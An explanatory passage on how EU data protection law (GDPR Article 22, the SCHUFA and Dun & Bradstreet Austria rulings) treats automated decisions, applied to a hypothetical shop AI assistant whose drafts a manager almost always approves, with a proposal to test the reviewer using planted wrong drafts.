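EU data protection law addresses the person's role in a decision more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having software only advise and a person decide.

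A bank refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

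The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Its main reason was that applicants would otherwise have nobody to hold to account for the score. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank would owe one but couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

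An organisation may still make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It must also protect the person's rights. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court did not define how strong the reliance has to be, and left national courts to establish the facts. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered the question later that month, in a case about software that the public employment service wanted to use to estimate job seekers' prospects and sort them into groups. A lower court had ruled that this was not an automated decision because advisers had the final say. The higher court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, because the answer depended on how far the estimate determined a person's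 group.

Hamburg's data protection authority drew a similar conclusion for AI in general in its response to the SCHUFA judgment. It said that whoever makes the final decision needs enough expertise and time to question the machine's result, and gave the example of systems that pre-sort job applications. A manager who had to approve three hundred drafts in a morning would not have enough time to do this.

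The Court of Justice returned to credit scores in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights. The judgment makes decisions easier to challenge, but it does not settle when a recommendation counts as a decision.

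### An assistant whose drafts are almost always accepted

Suppose the shop's assistant has the same permissions in December as in January, but the manager now accepts almost all its drafts. The shop does not make medical devices, and ordinary refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the table applies the FDA and AI Act rules by analogy to show which of them would reveal the change.

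| Rule | What it fixes | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Intended use, planned changes and pass marks | No new application if the supplier planned the improvement and the tests succeeded |
| AI Act, Articles 3 and 43 | Intended purpose and the changes planned at the first assessment | No new assessment, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Control of risks from feedback loops | Action needed if the assistant learns from the manager's approvals |
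| AI Act, Article 14 | People's ability to oversee the system | The manager must be able to reject drafts, but no rejection rate is required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The human's actual part in significant decisions | May apply once the manager's review has become a formality |

The rules on planned changes would not cover the transfer of real authority, because it happened in the manager's habits and not in the software. They would apply if the supplier started selling the assistant as a system that needs no review, since that would change its purpose. Article 22 can start to apply even if the software and its stated purpose stay the same, because it depends on how people use the result in practice.

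SCHUFA doesn't fit the shop exactly, because the Court was considering a score that one company sends to another, while the shop's manager and assistant work for the same business. Guidance that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 applies more directly. Under it, a person who routinely applies an automated result without any actual influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

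A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the manager has no influence. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. A careful manager who catches 16 of them and rejects nothing else accepts 98.4% of all drafts. A careless one who catches 2 accepts 99.8%. The acceptance rates are nearly the same, although one manager stops 80% of the mistakes and the other 10%. A court or regulator would learn more from the share of wrong drafts that the manager catches.

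Article 22 also applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a refund that a customer is legally owed might qualify, but refusing a $60 goodwill payment probably wouldn't. The human's role could therefore disappear from thousands of small decisions without any of these rules requiring the shop to restore it.

The shop could close part of this gap itself by borrowing the FDA's method. Its plan for updating the assistant could set a pass mark for the manager as well as for the model. The manager might have to catch at least 15 of 20 wrong drafts planted among the real ones. If the manager caught fewer, the shop would reduce the workload or change how the drafts are presented before installing the next version. This would test whether the manager can still find the remaining mistakes as the assistant becomes more accurate.
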